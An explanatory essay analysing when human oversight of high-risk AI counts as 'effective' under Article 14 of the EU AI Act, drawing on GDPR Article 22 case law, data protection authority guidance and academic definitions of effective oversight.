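# When human oversight of AI counts as effective under the EU AI Act

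## What Article 14 requires, and of whom

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its strictest product requirements apply to the AI systems it classes as high-risk. One of these requirements, Article 14, is that people must be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively" while it is in use. The Act does not define "effectively", so whether an arrangement satisfies Article 14 depends on how one interprets the word. An interpretation has to settle what the overseer must know, what she must be able to do about it, and whether she also needs the time and the will to do it.

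### High-risk systems, providers and deployers

Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* describes two ways an AI system can be high-risk. The first is if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU legislation already regulates and that an outside body must assess. AI in robot-assisted surgery is an example. The second is if its use appears in Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses in areas such as biometrics, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. A system on that list is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights.

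The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting tools among its examples of high-risk AI. Suppose a software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain uses it to sort 2,000 applications for store jobs. The software company is the provider, the body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The supermarket chain is the deployer. VDE, a German technology association, quotes the Act's definition of a deployer as a body "using an AI system under its authority" for non-personal purposes. The overseer is the recruiter the chain assigns to monitor the rankings.

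One body can be both provider and deployer, as when a public agency builds a tool and puts it into service for its own use. A deployer can also become a provider later, for instance by repurposing an ordinary system for a high-risk use. The original provider must then normally help the new one. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, this help includes information on "known limitations and failure modes" (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), which is much of what an overseer would want to know.

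The recruiter's presence at the end of the process does not make the ranking tool legally less risky. In draft guidelines of May 2026, the Commission took the view that human involvement does not affect a system's classification, because it cannot change the system's purpose or area of use, according to a summary on Mondaq. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* gives the example of a tool that ranks job applications, which stays high-risk even if an HR manager signs off on the final hire. Article 14 requires human oversight because the system is high-risk, so a company cannot avoid the article by putting a person at the end of the process.

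### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Under paragraph 1, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, high-risk systems must be designed, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that natural persons can effectively oversee them during the period in which they are in use. The requirement applies to the system and, strictly read, concerns a capability, which a ranking tool could have even on a day when no recruiter opens it. The Commission's short summary above the legal text, which it warns is not binding, omits the word "effectively" and refers only to designing systems "to allow human oversight". Most tools that display their output to somebody meet that weaker requirement.

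Under paragraph 2, oversight "shall aim to prevent or minimise" risks to people's health, safety or fundamental rights that arise from using the system as intended or from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It matters in particular where such risks persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality and accuracy, so the overseer deals largely with the risks that remain once the provider has met them. For the ranking tool, the obvious one is discrimination that remains after testing. Foreseeable misuse is a wide category, and it arguably includes a recruiter inviting the top twenty names without reading any files, since anyone selling a ranking tool can foresee that. Because the verb is "aim", paragraph 2 sets a goal for oversight but does not guarantee that oversight will reach it.

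Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". It allows two types of measures: those the provider builds into the system before sale, where this is technically feasible, and those the provider identifies for the deployer to implement. Because Article 14 allows "either one or both", a provider may in principle build in nothing and give the deployer a list of measures to implement, as long as the measures are commensurate and people can still oversee the system effectively.

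The most detailed part is paragraph 4. The provider has to supply the system in such a way that the overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things. For the supermarket's recruiter they might look like this:

- (a) To understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation, so as to detect and address anomalies. She would know that the tool was made for shop-floor jobs, and she would notice if applicants over fifty kept landing near the bottom.
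- (b) To "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.
- (c) To interpret the output correctly. A score of 82 might mean predicted performance in the job, or it might mean resemblance to people whom the chain hired before, and she would know which.
- (d) To decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. She could invite the applicant in place 340.
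- (e) To intervene in the system's operation or to stop it, through a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Points (a) to (c) concern what the overseer knows and keeps in mind, while (d) and (e) concern what she can do. The items are not equally demanding. Point (b) requires that she can stay aware of a bias, which is a good deal less than being able to resist it. Point (e) fits a surgical robot far better than a ranking tool, because halting the software changes nothing once the list of names is on the recruiter's desk. There, point (d) does the work. (A fifth paragraph adds a check by two people for remote biometric identification.)

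Recital 73, in the preamble to the Act, explains the drafters' aims. Under its opening sentence, providers should design systems so that "natural persons can oversee their functioning", make sure that users employ them as intended, and address their impacts over the whole lifecycle. Caitlin Andrews's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* presents this sentence as part of Article 14, but it does not appear there. The binding text requires effective oversight during the period of use. The lifecycle is longer and would include, for example, the months in which the software company retrains the tool. Andrews also describes mechanisms that help the overseer decide when to intervene. These too come from the recital and go slightly beyond the five points in Article 14, because a person may have an override button and understand the scores but still get no help from the system in recognising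 when to press it. Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but cannot create duties by themselves. A provider that ignored the recital's mechanisms would be in breach only if a court found them in Article 14, most likely in the word "effectively".

### Where the provider's duty stops and the deployer's begins

Article 14 is in the Act's section on requirements for AI systems. The duties of deployers, the organisations that use these systems, are in the next section, and the main one for oversight is Article 26(2). According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and "the necessary support".

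The provider's and deployer's responsibilities divide roughly at delivery. Before delivery, the provider decides what the recruiter can see and do, such as whether the screen shows reasons for a score, whether she can reorder the list, and whether the instructions for use include a warning about groups on which the tool performs badly. After delivery, the deployer decides who oversees the tool, what training she gets, and whether her boss will back her when she departs from the ranking. According to VDE, the provider implements oversight technically and the deployer assigns it to people.

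Other paragraphs of Article 26 connect the deployer's duties to the provider's. Deployers must use the system according to the provider's instructions (paragraph 1), but they remain free to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures "indicated by the provider" (paragraph 3). They must also monitor the system's operation. If they have reason to think that even correct use may present a risk as defined in Article 79(1), they must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, and suspend use (paragraph 5). Deployers can fall back on this last duty when the fault lies in the design. The supermarket chain cannot rebuild a screen that hides the reasons for the scores, but it can report the problem and, if the risk is serious enough, must stop using the tool.

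The provider and the deployer each depend on the other for things they do not control. The software company writes down its oversight measures before the first sale, without knowing whether a customer will assign one recruiter or ten to the 2,000 applications. Suppose its instructions include the sentence "a qualified person should review every rejection", and the chain gives the job to one well-trained recruiter with full authority and a single afternoon. The provider has identified a measure and the deployer has assigned a competent person, but she has only a few seconds for each file, and it would be odd to call the result effective. The most likely breach is of the duty to provide "necessary support" in Article 26(2), if support includes enough working hours, which the text leaves open. One could also argue that the provider's measure was never "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer"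 at such volumes, as Article 14(3) requires.

The word "effectively" appears in Article 14(1), which binds the provider, but neither it nor "effective" appears in Article 26, which requires the deployer to appoint people with certain qualities and support them. Article 26 also requires the deployer to monitor the system, but does not expressly require it to check how well the overseers perform. Perhaps that duty is implicit, since it is hard to know whether a person has the "necessary" competence for catching errors without looking at whether she catches any. This is part of a larger dispute over whether the law judges design or outcomes. In practice, many deployers do far less than check performance. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, teams that have to document their compliance with Article 26(2) point to an organisational chart and assume that this is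 enough. A chart can show the recruiter's position and perhaps whom she reports to, but it is poor evidence of her competence or training.

### What the word "effectively" leaves open

Because the Act does not define effective oversight, its meaning has to be inferred from the rest of Article 14, most naturally from the five abilities in paragraph 4. How far they settle the meaning depends on what kind of list they form. The text gives some support to three answers, but none fits it well.

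The list in paragraph 4 could be complete. The paragraph opens with "For the purpose of implementing paragraphs 1, 2 and 3", which sounds like an instruction for how to comply, and no "in particular" or "among other things" introduces the five points. The drafters knew how to mark a list as open, since they used "including" in point (a) and "for example" in point (c). On this reading, a provider that has enabled all five abilities has met the requirement that people can effectively oversee its system. Providers would welcome that, but the word "effectively" would then add nothing to the five points. Oversight would also count as effective when the overseer understands the tool, knows about automation bias, and can read the scores and override them, but the design gives her eight seconds for each case.

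Alternatively, the five abilities are minimum conditions. A system must have all of them to comply but may still fail, because paragraph 1 is a separate requirement with its own standard, and paragraph 2 states the goal by which to interpret it. This reading gives every paragraph a function, which lawyers generally count in a reading's favour. However, the abilities are required only "as appropriate and proportionate", and a true minimum would not vary with the circumstances. For example, nobody would fault the ranking tool for lacking a halt "in a safe state" if there is nothing unsafe to halt.

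The abilities could also be read as indicators, meaning evidence for or against effectiveness that an authority weighs together with everything else it knows about the system. The main support for this reading is the same phrase about proportionality. But this reading makes the requirement less predictable. If all five abilities are merely evidence, a provider could leave out the override and argue that excellent explanations make up for it, which is difficult to reconcile with the mandatory "shall" that governs the whole paragraph.

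The text probably best supports reading the abilities as minimum conditions, except that each is compulsory only where it is appropriate to the system, and the provider must be able to justify leaving one out. This is a judgement based on the Act's wording and structure. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the last word on the Act, has not yet been able to rule on the point because the provisions do not yet apply.

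Meanwhile, people who work with the Act fill the gap with their own ideas of oversight. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute in Mannheim, told Andrews that human oversight at its most basic means that a person can intervene or overrule an algorithm's decision. That corresponds to points (d) and (e) but leaves out understanding. Walter was describing a minimum, and in the same interview he warned against treating oversight as a panacea. Still, a provider that treated this minimum as the full requirement would build little more than an override button.

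### Dates of application and the missing guidance

These requirements do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and the Council postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Articles 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of Annex III, including the ranking tool, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of product law. The legislators said they postponed the rules because technical standards and guidance were late and national authorities were being set up slowly.

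They did not touch the wording of Article 14. The Omnibus goes through the Act article by article, and its amendments pass from Article 11 straight to Article 17, and later from Article 25 to Article 27. The Commission's online text, which flags passages that the Omnibus added or changed, shows no flag in Article 14. What did change is how far the article reaches:

- A high-risk system already on the market, or in service, before its date of application stays outside the rules unless its design changes significantly after that date. A ranking tool that private employers first bought in early 2027 could thus run for years without having to meet Article 14. For systems intended for public authorities there is a final deadline of 2 August 2030.
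- Machinery has moved to a part of the Act where Article 14 does not apply directly. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.
- For some other regulated products, the Commission may limit specific requirements, including those of Article 14, where product law already gives equivalent or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which.

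The Omnibus has softened Article 4 of the Act, on AI literacy, which VDE uses to explain the overseer's "competence" in Article 26(2). Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. They now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee "any specific level" of it in any individual. This change probably did not weaken the deployer's oversight duty, because Article 26(2) calls for the competence "necessary" for the oversight task, and the legislators did not change that sentence. If competence meant no more than literacy in the Article 4 sense, the amendment would have weakened the duty without mentioning it.

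The European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk but, it appears, not on what the requirements for those systems mean. In January 2026, its *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) announced guidance during the year on both classification and how to comply with "the various high-risk requirements". MLex's *EU Commission splits AI Act's guidelines on high-risk systems* reports that the Commission's AI Office had told EU countries it would handle the two separately. The classification drafts came out on 19 May 2026 in three parts, covering general principles, Annex III systems and Annex I systems, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026).

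Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high-risk AI systems* (2026) says these drafts also address the requirements, including human oversight. That is hard to reconcile with the disclaimer in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which limits their purpose to clarifying classification under Article 6 and giving examples. The drafts do mention Article 14, to explain that having a human in the process does not change a system's classification, and this may be the only basis for the law firm's description. By early October 2026 there was no sign of separate guidelines on the requirements, even in draft, although the Commission had adopted guidelines on the Article 50 transparency obligations, which have applied since 2 August.

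The Omnibus still requires the Commission to issue guidelines on oversight. Under Article 96 of the Act, these must now address the application of Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which cover both the provider's and the deployer's side of oversight. Article 96 sets a date, 1 August 2027, only for guidelines on how the Act fits together with product legislation. For the rest, the recitals call for support measures "in due time". Lewis Silkin points out that the classification guidelines will not be binding even in their final form, because it is for the Court of Justice to interpret the Act authoritatively. The same would hold for any Commission guidance on the word "effectively".

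## The difference between a human being present and a human overseeing

A "human in the loop" may not oversee anything. In computer science, the phrase can mean someone who labels training examples for a learning system, or a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. Because there is no official guidance on the word "effectively" in Article 14, a company may read the article as requiring only that a person be somewhere in the process.

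### Gates and switches

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies human involvement by its causal role. A human in the loop must contribute before the process can produce a decision, while a human on the loop can correct a process that otherwise runs without her. The paper compares the first to a gate and the second to a switch. Suppose the supermarket's ranking tool also drafts rejection letters. The recruiter is in the loop if no letter goes out until she confirms it, and on the loop if the tool sends the letters at midnight unless she steps in.

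Requiring a human's approval and allowing a human veto can look almost the same on a screen. The scale of automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) puts them on neighbouring levels. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. Baum and Laux object that the two differ in kind. The difference matters most when the recruiter is off sick, because applicants wait for an answer if her approval is required, but if she only has a veto, the letters go out unread, including those she would have stopped.

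Whether someone is a gate or a switch also depends on the process, so saying that there is a human in the loop is incomplete without naming the process. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that changes lanes only after the driver confirms, but picks its own route unless he overrides it. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for the route. When the car brakes in an emergency, he cannot react in time to be either, but he may have set the braking sensitivity beforehand, which Baum and Laux count as a corrective role exercised in advance. The recruiter's role is also mixed, since the ranking appears whether or not she is at her desk, while the letters wait for her.

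### The clerk who clicks "approve"

Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor operations and intervene if necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks from the AI. They treat oversight as a corrective role, a kind of switch, that also requires preparation and capacity.

Suppose a system in a benefits office proposes which payments to stop, and no letter goes out until a clerk clicks "approve". He gets through 400 cases a day without opening a file. He is in the loop, since every letter needs his approval, but he would approve a mistaken letter as readily as a correct one. This is called rubber-stamping, which means routinely approving outputs without assessing them. On Baum and Laux's account, he is not an overseer, and it is hard to disagree.

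A low override rate alone is not enough to distinguish rubber-stamping from agreement. Suppose a colleague opens all 400 files, finds nothing wrong and approves every one. Her record for the day looks exactly like that of a reviewer who rubber-stamps them all. The difference is what would have happened if one of the letters had been wrong. Baum and Laux make this point about an overseer who watches a process and deliberately leaves it alone. She doesn't change the output, but she would have intervened if it had been defective.

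The clerk has real counterparts in Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019 and produced debt notices by comparing welfare claimants' reported income with tax data. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that put volume before accuracy. The organisation was largely responsible for this rubber-stamping, which is a reason not to treat it as a personal failing of the clerk.

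Suppose the benefits clerk has training and enough time, reads the files, and refuses the letters that are wrong. His mandatory sign-off is still a gate in Baum and Laux's terms, and they hold that an overseer, as overseer, is not a necessary link in the chain. Although most people would call his work oversight, Baum and Laux would presumably say that he has two roles, one as a gate and one as a switch, and that he oversees only as a switch.

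Baum and Laux's requirement that an overseer stand outside the chain seems stricter than it needs to be. The good clerk is prepared, monitors, can intervene and reduces risk, which is everything their definition of an overseer lists. Standing outside the chain is an extra condition, and the AI Act does not apply it consistently either. Under Article 14(5), a deployer of certain remote biometric identification systems may generally not act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it, so the article on oversight itself includes a gate. Gates even have an advantage over switches, because nothing happens if the person does nothing. Baum and Laux say that they are not trying to interpret the Act's own terms, so this does not refute them, but it would be a mistake to conclude from their paper that Article 14 always requires a switch. Their argument that a person's being indispensable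 to a process is no evidence that she oversees it holds up well and matters more for the law.

### One person in both roles

Few deployers can afford a separate person to watch the one who works with the tool. The supermarket's recruiter has to process the applications and also notice when the ranking goes wrong. Baum and Laux call this role duality. It helps that someone who uses a tool every day is engaged and knows how it tends to behave. But she is also part of the process she is supposed to judge. Her job is to fill vacancies, and questioning the ranking slows that down.

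Long use of a system can also affect an overseer's judgement in a way she may not notice. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees a warning system in intensive care, which raises alerts on its own and whose priorities she can override. After enough time with it, her own sense of which patients are likely to deteriorate comes partly from the system's predictions, even when she overrules an alert. Baum and Laux consider her position precarious because an overseer needs to be able to assess the system at least partly independently of it.

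They propose two remedies. One is to spread oversight over several layers, so that someone further from the work supplies the distance that the person at the front lacks. In the supermarket chain, the recruiter would check individual applications, an analyst at head office would review each month how the tool treats different age groups, and a compliance officer would verify that both do so. The analyst has no vacancies to fill, which makes it easier for her to keep that distance, but she sees only totals, and only after the fact. If she discovers in March that the tool has been marking down applicants over fifty, those it sorted out in January have probably already received their rejections. Layered oversight is therefore better at correcting the system than at protecting individual applicants, and a firm with a single HR employee cannot set it up.

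The other remedy is epistemic: designers can build in something that exposes disagreement between the operator's judgement and an independent benchmark. A simple version is to record the recruiter's own view of a batch of applications before she sees the scores, and the EDPS suggests much the same for tasks that are not urgent. This takes time, and it works only if the benchmark is independent. Comparing her view with the chain's past hires would prove little if the developers trained the tool on those hires. Baum and Laux concede that neither remedy removes the tension, and they ask designers to try to reduce it.

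### Article 22 of the GDPR

European law had to distinguish real from nominal human involvement well before the AI Act. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way, such as the refusal of a loan. The right has exceptions for contracts, authorisation by law and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention afterwards.

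If "solely" is read literally, a single click by a human would put a decision outside Article 22. The data protection authorities rejected this reading in their guidelines on automated decisions. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes the guidelines: oversight of the decision must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and controllers cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". The guidelines call for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The clerk with 400 unopened files does not meet this standard, so his office's decisions are still solely automated.

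The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, holding in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a third party, such as a bank, "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to meet their payment obligations. A woman whose loan application had failed wanted to know how the agency had arrived at her score. The agency argued that it only supplied a number and that its business partners made the decisions. Accepting that argument would have left a gap in protection, because the bank would be the decision-maker but would generally not know how the score was calculated, while the agency would know but would owe no explanation.

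In the distinction between gates and switches, an employee who has to sign off a loan is a gate, because the bank could not grant or refuse the loan without her. SCHUFA shows that her role does not settle whether Article 22 applies, because the test was how far the outcome depended on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case, and the judgment sets no threshold for weaker reliance. Baum and Laux therefore treat whether a score is legally a "decision" as separate from their causal analysis.

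The Dutch tax office, for example, uses automated tools to select tax returns for checks. In October 2024 the Dutch data protection authority gave the government its opinion on them (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten*, 2024). According to the government's summary of that opinion for the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2025), the tax office may select returns automatically without a specific legal basis if the selection only helps staff decide whether to ask questions or gather information. Any consequences for the taxpayer must come after meaningful human intervention, and further conditions apply. A member of parliament wondered whether the authority was being more lenient than the SCHUFA ruling allows (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens*, 2025).

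The tax office (Belastingdienst) had trouble meeting even this standard. Its response to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens lists three concerns the authority had raised, including that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the tax office could not yet demonstrate it. The authority urged the tax office to submit a plan by 1 December 2025 for testing its selection tools against the legal requirements. Employees were working on the selected cases, but the tax office lacked evidence that they were doing more than processing them.

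### What carries over to Article 14

Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with authority and competence, which is almost word for word what the guidelines require of a reviewer. The preference for substance over form also carries over, probably with more force, because "effectively" appears in Article 14 itself, while "meaningful" comes from guidelines. If a token reviewer's involvement doesn't make a decision even partly human under the GDPR, it would be strange for it to count as effective oversight under the AI Act.

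Other parts of the older standard do not transfer, because the two articles have different functions. Article 22 gives individuals a right concerning decisions about them. Article 14 sets a requirement for products, including systems such as surgical robots whose risks have little to do with personal data. An organisation can therefore satisfy one and breach the other. If the supermarket chain lets the tool reject applicants automatically while a trained supervisor watches the results and can stop it at any time, the oversight may well be effective, at least when she has the time and information to catch errors. But a rejection that no human has considered is still solely automated. Conversely, a recruiter might carefully decide every application herself without having learned that the tool scores applicants with foreign diplomas badly. Her decisions are not solely automated under Article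 22, but she lacks the understanding of the tool's limitations that Article 14(4)(a) calls for.

Baum and Laux argue that good supervision under Article 14 of the AI Act may protect people better than the case-by-case review that the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR appears to require. They are comparing Article 14 at its best with the bare wording of Article 22. Their claim is plausible if the alternative is a clerk who rubber-stamps decisions, but the guidelines already rule that out. The advantage over a reviewer who meets the guidelines is much less clear, especially for an applicant whose file the supervisor never opens. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, is less optimistic about both laws and argues that they fall short on the qualitative aspects of human oversight.

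The GDPR and the AI Act differ most in what an organisation gains by adding a person. Meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it does not exempt a system from any part of the AI Act. According to Data Protection Report, the Commission warns in its draft classification guidelines that a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

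Human involvement still plays a minor part in classification under the drafts. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems in the listed areas, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare a human assessment, and the way people are involved can help to show that a system does no more than that. Data Protection Report gives the example of a tool that writes job descriptions. It may be exempt if the recruiter has already listed the tasks and qualifications, but not if the tool derives the qualifications from a rough description of the job, even if the recruiter signs off on the result. The ranking tool could not be exempt in any case, since a system that profiles people stays high-risk even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption.

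The consultation on the drafts ran until 23 June 2026. It is not clear whether the Commission has adopted a final version since then.

### Criteria from the data protection authorities

Regulators have become more specific about how overseeing a system differs from merely being present. In its 2025 report, the EDPS defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, as opposed to a formality or a symbolic gesture. It defines "effective" oversight as human involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, in particular by preventing or mitigating harm. Under the second definition, a well-trained overseer with every power she needs would still not be effective if she made no difference to the results. The EDPS relies on a study by Sterz and colleagues for the conditions that make oversight effective. The EDPS also states that it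 is not offering a legal interpretation, so neither definition settles what "effectively" means in Article 14.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's most useful proposal here is a presumption of automation. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as if it were operating autonomously and organise effective oversight of it. The proposal responds to what some scholars call "quasi-automation", in which a person formally decides but in practice follows the machine. From 2017, police in Durham, England, used a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool. Under the presumption, the police could not have used the officers' formal power as proof that humans were deciding, and would have had to show that somebody was checking the tool.

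The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens groups its criteria in the consultation draft under people, technology and design, process, and governance. They include the reviewer's competence, screen layout, workload and authority, as well as later testing. Several concern whether she can contribute anything that the algorithm cannot. In one example, an algorithm marks a warehouse employee as an underperformer because he clocked in late, and the reviewer sees that he had a dentist's appointment. The authority warns that if she cannot take such facts into account, the decision may still count as solely automated. It is also wary of an interface that only lets her choose yes or no, where she could once have found a tailored solution. To stop the work from becoming routine, it suggests mixing in cases that the algorithm did not select, so that reviewers cannot assume every case is suspicious.

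The Dutch draft and Baum and Laux differ on how closely the human should be involved in the decision. The Dutch authority considers human intervention less meaningful when a person merely checks an algorithm's finished output, because by then the decision has essentially been made. It prefers that the person take part earlier, although it accepts that a thorough analysis at the end can be enough. Baum and Laux want the overseer to stay outside the chain and keep her distance. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the two positions address different questions. The Dutch authority is asking whether a human made the decision, which requires her to be involved in it. There is more reason to value distance when the question is whether a human is controlling the system's risks. A deployer of the ranking tool may have to satisfy both requirements, which may take more than one recruiter.

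The Dutch Data Protection Authority published its final guidance on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), which describes a four-pillar framework. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a Dutch government notice, stresses that intervention should serve a practical purpose and not be merely symbolic.

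In May 2026 the EDPS turned its ideas into a list for the EU's institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). Under the heading that oversight is "a safeguard, not a formality", the EDPS asks whether the organisation has set indicators for oversight, such as the rate at which people detect errors, and whether it reports them to management. The EDPS also calls for a maximum workload per shift, a job description that expressly mentions overriding the system, and the authority to halt it without fear of reprisal. Another item is that operators should do no other tasks while they are overseeing. Taken at face value, this would bar the recruiter from overseeing the ranking while she uses it to fill vacancies, which is a stricter answer to role duality than either of Baum and Laux's remedies.

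The EDPS says that the checklist is not a tool for formal compliance assessment, and the Dutch draft warns against being used as one. Neither document is binding under the AI Act. The EDPS's views may still carry some weight in practice, because the Act makes it the market surveillance authority for the EU's own institutions, and it will have to judge whether Article 14 is more than a formality there. The EDPS also does not accept oversight as an excuse for poor design. If a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, the EDPS considers the design deficient and says that the system should not go into production until the organisation has dealt with the risks.

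## The four-condition definition and its fit with Article 14

The EDPS took its conditions for effective oversight from a definition that Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) proposed in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that earlier work had discussed who should oversee AI systems and whether people do it well, but had not properly answered when oversight is effective. Under their definition, oversight is effective when the overseer meets four conditions: she can change something, knows enough, is in control of her own actions, and wants to do the job properly.

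### The argument from risk

Sterz and colleagues start from the idea that oversight should be useful, so they judge it by how well it achieves its objective. They take the main objective to be risk mitigation, but acknowledge that choosing a different one, such as better accuracy, might lead to a different definition. Their choice is easy to defend for interpreting Article 14, because paragraph 2 makes preventing or minimising risks the aim of oversight.

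The next premise is about what a person needs in order to mitigate risks reliably. Suppose the supermarket's ranking tool has misread a good applicant's CV and put him in place 340. The recruiter can usually correct this only if she has some way of inviting him out of order, realises that his place is wrong, is alert enough to act, and cares. If any of these is missing, he will probably get a rejection. Sterz and colleagues turn the four requirements into definitions:

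- Causal power is the power to "establish a sufficient causal connection" to the relevant part of the world. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that assesses university applications it may be enough to override the output and report problems to the provider. A broken stop button is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. A working button that would halt a whole production line for no reason is a real option, though an unattractive one.
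- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation in which the overseer has to decide. She needs to know roughly what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would lead to. She can be ignorant of a good deal else.
- Self-control is the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow through with it. A severely sleep-deprived overseer lacks it, and so does one whose job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander.
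- Fitting intentions are intentions that suit the role. An overseer must intend to mitigate risks while giving other people's interests their due weight. A racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the high rankings of people of colour may have the other three qualities in full.

An overseer is effective, on this definition, if and only if she has all four.

The definition claims more than the argument supports. The argument shows at most that people *usually* cannot mitigate risks reliably without the four qualities. The definition drops the "usually" and adds that anyone who has all four is effective. The argument can easily be extended to support this addition, since someone who knows how to avert a harm, is able to and wants to will normally do it. The one exception seems deliberate. Fitting intentions include weighing other interests, so a good overseer may let a small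 risk pass if, for example, stopping a hospital's triage system overnight would be worse.

The boundaries between the conditions are not sharp. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (edited by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, summarises a talk in which Langer and Sterz, two of the seven researchers, merged causal power and self-control, leaving three conditions. Keeping the two separate is useful in practice because the person who designs the override button rarely plans the shifts. Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight, from explanations on the screen to time pressure, and note which conditions each one typically affects. Training is the only factor they connect with all four. They deliberately leave competence out of the definition because the other conditions already cover its two parts, knowing what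 to do and being able to do it.

### Responsibility plus fitting intentions

Sterz and colleagues also state their definition in a shorter form, in which an overseer is effective if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. They adopt a fairly standard account of moral responsibility, on which a person is responsible for something if she has causal power over it, knows enough about her situation, and controls her own actions. These are three of the four conditions, and fitting intentions are the fourth. The racist admissions officer is responsible for what happens but is not an effective overseer, because the officer's intentions are not fitting. A well-meaning colleague with a broken stop button lacks causal power, and so is neither responsible nor effective.

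The formula is therefore only as good as the account of responsibility behind it, and that account handles people who choose not to know badly. Suppose a benefits clerk has plenty of time but approves letters without opening the files, so he does not know that a particular letter is wrong. On a literal reading of the account, he lacks sufficient knowledge and is not responsible for the letter, which seems far too lenient. One could reply that he was responsible earlier, when he decided to leave the files closed. Or one could read "access" to include what he could easily have found out. The second reply fits the formula better. The clerk then meets three conditions and lacks only fitting intentions, which makes him responsible but ineffective.

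Some evidence suggests that people experience these conditions as connected. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight involving a drone crash, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. But this is evidence about how responsible people feel, and an overseer with a working stop button could still feel powerless. Sterz and colleagues also warn that their account is not a blueprint for legal responsibility.

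They also hold that effectiveness comes in degrees. One overseer can be more effective than another, and calling someone simply "effective" means that she is effective enough for the context in which she works. They leave open how much is enough, so an authority can use the four conditions to decide what to examine, but not what level to require. This is the hard part for Article 14, because an authority must eventually decide whether or not people can effectively oversee a given system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes setting clear standards for this as a continuing challenge. The lawyers at the Dagstuhl seminar concluded that legal criteria alone cannot settle the question and that any threshold requires a normative judgement.

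### Luck, teams and undetectable errors

An overseer in a factory falls asleep, and her elbow presses the stop button a second before the robot would have hit a colleague. She has prevented an injury without knowing or intending it, so she was not effective under the definition. This seems right, because nobody would want to rely on such an accident.

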